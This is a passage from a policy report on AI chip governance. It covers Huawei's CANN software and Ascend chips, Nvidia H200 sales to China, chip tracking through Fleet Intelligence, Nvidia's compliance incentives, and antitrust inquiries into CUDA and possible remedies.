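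In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, and later set a deadline of December 31. It has since published much of the code on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. It promised open interfaces for the compiler instead of the full source code. Huawei is also changing its hardware to suit programmers used to Nvidia. Its Ascend 950 generation adds a way to program individual threads, as CUDA does, and can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces.

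Opening CANN lets customers fix bugs themselves and write fast kernels without waiting for Huawei's engineers. Huawei still controls the chips, because the code mostly runs on Ascend hardware and Huawei writes the firmware, so a Chinese authority could still work through Huawei. Huawei has done with CANN much of what Nvidia would do if it published CUDA's source code.

### Training and serving models on Ascend chips

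Chinese companies have found it much easier to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train models on them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend, with Huawei's engineers in its offices, but had not completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. A month later, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with support for Ascend, including kernels in the portable language TileLang. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its systems could run it.

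Large training runs on Ascend are possible, however. In 2025 Huawei's researchers described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that they trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed

6 × 1.35 × 10¹¹ × 1.32 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold for extra duties and about a ninth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law. Huawei had the advantage of designing both the chip and the software. Zhipu, an independent Chinese developer, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Ascend, but image models usually need far less computing than leading language models.

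DeepSeek's failed run supports Huang's claim that CUDA still locks in Chinese developers, at least for training. Pangu Ultra shows that a team with enough expertise could already overcome this obstacle in 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

### Huawei's shortage of chips

In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei sold the equivalent of about 132,000 Nvidia H100s by Epoch AI's measure, or 4.5% of what Nvidia sold. Its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes advanced chips with older equipment that requires more steps and tends to produce more defective chips. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese memory makers have struggled to replace it. Some of Huawei's earlier output also relied on processor dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, but that supply ended in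 2024.

Huawei can publish CANN, and AI agents can help fix its faults, but neither increases the supply of chips. Export controls therefore encourage Chinese developers to move away from CUDA, but those developers won't quickly get enough hardware to stop using Nvidia's chips. This favours Amodei's side of the argument for now, because a Chinese company that buys H200s can use them in addition to all the Ascend chips it can get.

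Huang still has a reasonable point about engineers' time. Programmers who work on H200s are not finding bugs in CANN, so selling H200s to China might delay improvements to Huawei's software even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. That delay would matter most once Chinese factories could supply the whole market. But the sales would have an immediate downside for the United States, because Chinese developers would use the H200s to train their models.

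### Beijing's limits on Nvidia's sales

Washington has often reopened the market only for Beijing to narrow it.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | – |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Questions Nvidia about the H20's security and discourages purchases |
| September 2025 | – | Tells large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D |
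| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds | Tells customs officers to keep the H200 out |
| May–August 2026 | Grants H200 licences | Approves limited imports case by case |

Lutnick's remark about addiction may have contributed to China's decision to discourage H20 purchases. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials acted in response to his comments, which they found insulting. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Sacks conceded that December that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors, much as critics of the sales had predicted.

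H200s have since reached China in small numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of them must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

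Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) think Beijing wants to ease a temporary shortage of computing for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Keeping most of the Nvidia chips abroad fits that aim, because Chinese companies get the computing power while data centres at home have to buy Chinese chips. It also means those companies' engineers will keep using CUDA for some of their most demanding work.

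These sales matter far more to China than to Nvidia. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a full allowance of 100,000 would provide about three-quarters as much computing power as the chips Huawei sold in the last quarter of 2025. That would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 90 days. ByteDance's 10,000 chips would need almost ten months for one run of that size. H200 sales to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to EconoTimes. Chinese restrictions left the company with licensed chips it couldn't sell, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion on H200 products in the first half of its financial year.

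China already wanted its own chips before the American controls, but the controls have made Chinese companies more willing to put up with the faults of Huawei's CANN software. Resumed sales have not reversed this, because Beijing learned in April 2025 that Washington could block even the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The leverage the United States gets from refusing sales is therefore weakening faster over China's software than over its supply of chips.

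### The dispute over backdoors in the H20

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

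Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post rejecting both backdoors and kill switches. He argued that the features that let owners locate or erase their phones remotely are not a precedent for a hardware kill switch, because they are optional software under the user's control. He approved of open monitoring software that customers know about and consent to.

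The timing suggests that Beijing had commercial and political motives as well as security ones, but its suspicion had some basis. Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's kernel-level driver but not that of the signed firmware beneath it, so they can't check for themselves that the firmware is harmless. Huawei's foreign customers have the same problem, which is partly why several Western governments barred Huawei from their 5G networks.

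### Whether tracking breaks Nvidia's promise

Sixteen months after the summons, Nvidia began to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports which country a GPU is in. This does not contradict the literal promise in Reber's post, because the tool is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Nvidia announced it publicly, customers can read its code, and the company has not described any function that shuts a chip down.

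But it does break with the principle behind the promise. Reber defended phone tracking as optional and under the user's control, whereas a neocloud in Malaysia that refuses Fleet Intelligence now risks losing its supply of chips, so its consent is less freely given. The data may also go to BIS in an audit, so the service no longer serves only the customer.

In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, urged Congress to keep a tracking mandate out of the defence bill. The council warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia itself added to that impression less than three months later.

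To repair some of the damage, Nvidia could commit in its contracts never to disable a chip remotely and accept audited limits on the data it collects. But customers would reasonably ask whether Nvidia would keep that commitment if the US government ordered it not to.

### What Nvidia gains and risks

Compliance gives Nvidia export licences, some protection from penalties and a chance to shape the rules. Its gain from turning away a suspicious customer depends on how many other customers are waiting. Suppose it receives an order like the one that ended up in Russia, for 8,000 chips at $300 million. With a gross margin of 75%, the sale would bring in $225 million. The civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, here $600 million, so the penalty alone deters the sale only if its probability is above

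225 / 600 = 37.5%

But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same 8,000 chips to another buyer, so refusing the order costs it almost nothing. Nvidia would be much more tempted to accept in a slump, when a regulator would most need it to be strict. Penalties worse than fines, such as losing export privileges, would also strongly deter a company of Nvidia's size.

Nvidia's liability for what customers later do with its chips depends partly on what it knew, which gives it an incentive not to find out. US rules count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but officials have to prove it. A tool like Fleet Intelligence changes this incentive, because Nvidia could hardly claim not to know about 3,000 missing chips once it had a record of them.

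Some evidence about Nvidia's past conduct comes from its general counsel, Tim Teter, whom congressional staff interviewed on December 2, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports him saying that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. If 200 customers each lost track of 50 chips, 10,000 would be missing, as many as ByteDance legally received. Teter also said Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation, in October 2025. Nvidia later blocked related companies, but may not have told the server makers that sell its chips in Southeast Asia about the later block.

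The committee's Republican majority chose these points for a summary and did not publish a transcript with it, so some context may be missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Still, a refusal to sell has little effect if distributors don't hear about it.

The same summary describes a conflict of interest in the H200 sales. In early 2026, Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for the exports. Teter shared them with Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position to American officials. Governments often consult industry about new rules, but here Nvidia was speaking for the customers the rules would restrict. The government also had conflicting aims, as *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information,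 reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Relying on one company's management

A check at Nvidia also depends on who runs the company. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. The board reinstated him on November 23, after what Nvidia called input "from senior levels of the United States government". *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had publicly asked for his return the day before.

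Nothing suggests that the chips' signing keys or Fleet Intelligence's data were at risk in those eleven days. But the episode shows how much a government would rely on a few people. Foreign customers have also now seen a president publicly call for a particular person to run the company that makes their chips, which makes it harder for Nvidia to persuade them that it would resist an improper request for their data.

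Huang's account of smuggling has also changed. In 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. When committee staff asked him about smuggling on December 1, 2026, he did not deny that it had occurred and called it a "complex problem", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The earlier assurance came from the chief executive of the company selling the chips, and it was evidently a poor substitute for data on where they were.

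Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and created a board committee of independent directors for national security and export controls. These should help, but the company can reorganise them or change its tracking policy when its management or interests change. At the hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A law that set Nvidia's duties and gave someone outside the company access to its records would rely less on that trust.

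### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

While export officials use Nvidia's market position, competition authorities are asking whether the company has abused it. The French authority has been the most explicit about CUDA. In September 2023, its investigators searched the offices of a graphics-card company that press reports identified as Nvidia. In June 2024, the authority published an opinion on generative AI in which it raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers need, and about Nvidia's investments in AI-focused cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

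That opinion covered the whole industry and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. The authority's separate investigation of the company was almost complete in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, but an order to change the terms on which Nvidia offers CUDA would matter more for compute governance than a fine.

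The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's wider practices for years and has recently begun examining particular deals too. One is a licence agreement with the chip startup Groq. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that officials are asking whether the companies designed the deal to avoid antitrust rules. It values the deal at $17 billion, while other accounts say $20 billion. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the department is also examining whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, would give it control of a key distribution point for AI.

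Hugging Face is relevant to governance as well as competition. People download models from it to run on any company's chips, so its owner could learn something about AI use that a check on Nvidia's GPUs would miss. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds that buy its chips may lead to a further case.

The European Commission has gone less far. In December 2024 it unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides GPUs among different jobs. Press reports that month said Commission staff were asking whether Nvidia ties its products together, but such questions often lead to no action.

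China's competition regulator opened its own case the same month. When it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law, and continued its investigation. American export controls had forbidden Nvidia to sell its best chips in China, so Nvidia could not easily satisfy both governments. In November 2025, the White House said that China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies.

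| Authority | Main concern | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| France | Dependence on CUDA, investments in cloud companies | Investigation almost complete in July 2026 |
| US Justice Department | General practices, the Groq and Hugging Face deals | Still investigating in autumn 2026 |
| European Commission | The Run:ai purchase, possible tying | Approved the purchase in December 2024 |
| China | Conditions on the Mellanox purchase | Preliminary finding in September 2025, then a promise to end such cases |

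### What a remedy would do to the chokepoint

If an authority finds that Nvidia has abused its position, it could order changes that make CUDA easier to leave. Some of these changes would affect the chokepoint much more than others.

| Possible remedy | Effect on the cost of leaving | Effect on Nvidia's control of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the licence's ban on translating compiled CUDA code | Lower, especially for users without the source code | None |
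| License Nvidia's libraries for use on rivals' chips | Much lower, if rivals can tune them | None |
| Publish the firmware's source code but keep the signing keys | Little change | Outsiders can inspect it, but Nvidia still decides what runs |
| Let owners install firmware they have signed themselves | Little change | Largely ends it |

None of the four is an announced proposal. The first two would help competition most but would not change Nvidia's signed firmware. Only the last would stop a regulator from enforcing a rule through the chip, and it would do little to help AMD or Google, which need to win customers for their own chips.

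Opening CUDA would still weaken the chokepoint indirectly. In the earlier example of a $20 million port, a check at Nvidia could cost a buyer up to about $8 million a year before the buyer switched to an equally priced rival. If a remedy cut the cost of the port to $5 million, that limit would fall to about $2 million. If Nvidia's share of new computing power fell from 65% to 50% as a result, the check would lose nearly a quarter of its coverage, although Nvidia would have just as much control over each chip it sold.

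Governments that rely on Nvidia to enforce export controls might hesitate to open its market to competitors. That would be a poor reason to protect CUDA, because governments could apply the same checks to every large chip maker, which would preserve coverage without keeping customers locked in to Nvidia. An order to open CUDA could also exempt signing keys and attestation secrets, much as the 2002 Microsoft settlement exempted information that would compromise security systems.

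Refusals to supply are harder to deal with. Nvidia now has a legitimate reason to turn away a neocloud that it considers a smuggling risk, but it also invests in some neoclouds that compete with the ones it turns away. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether Nvidia refused a customer for security reasons or to protect an investment. BIS could require Nvidia to record its reason for each refusal and let the customer appeal to an official with no stake in the sale.
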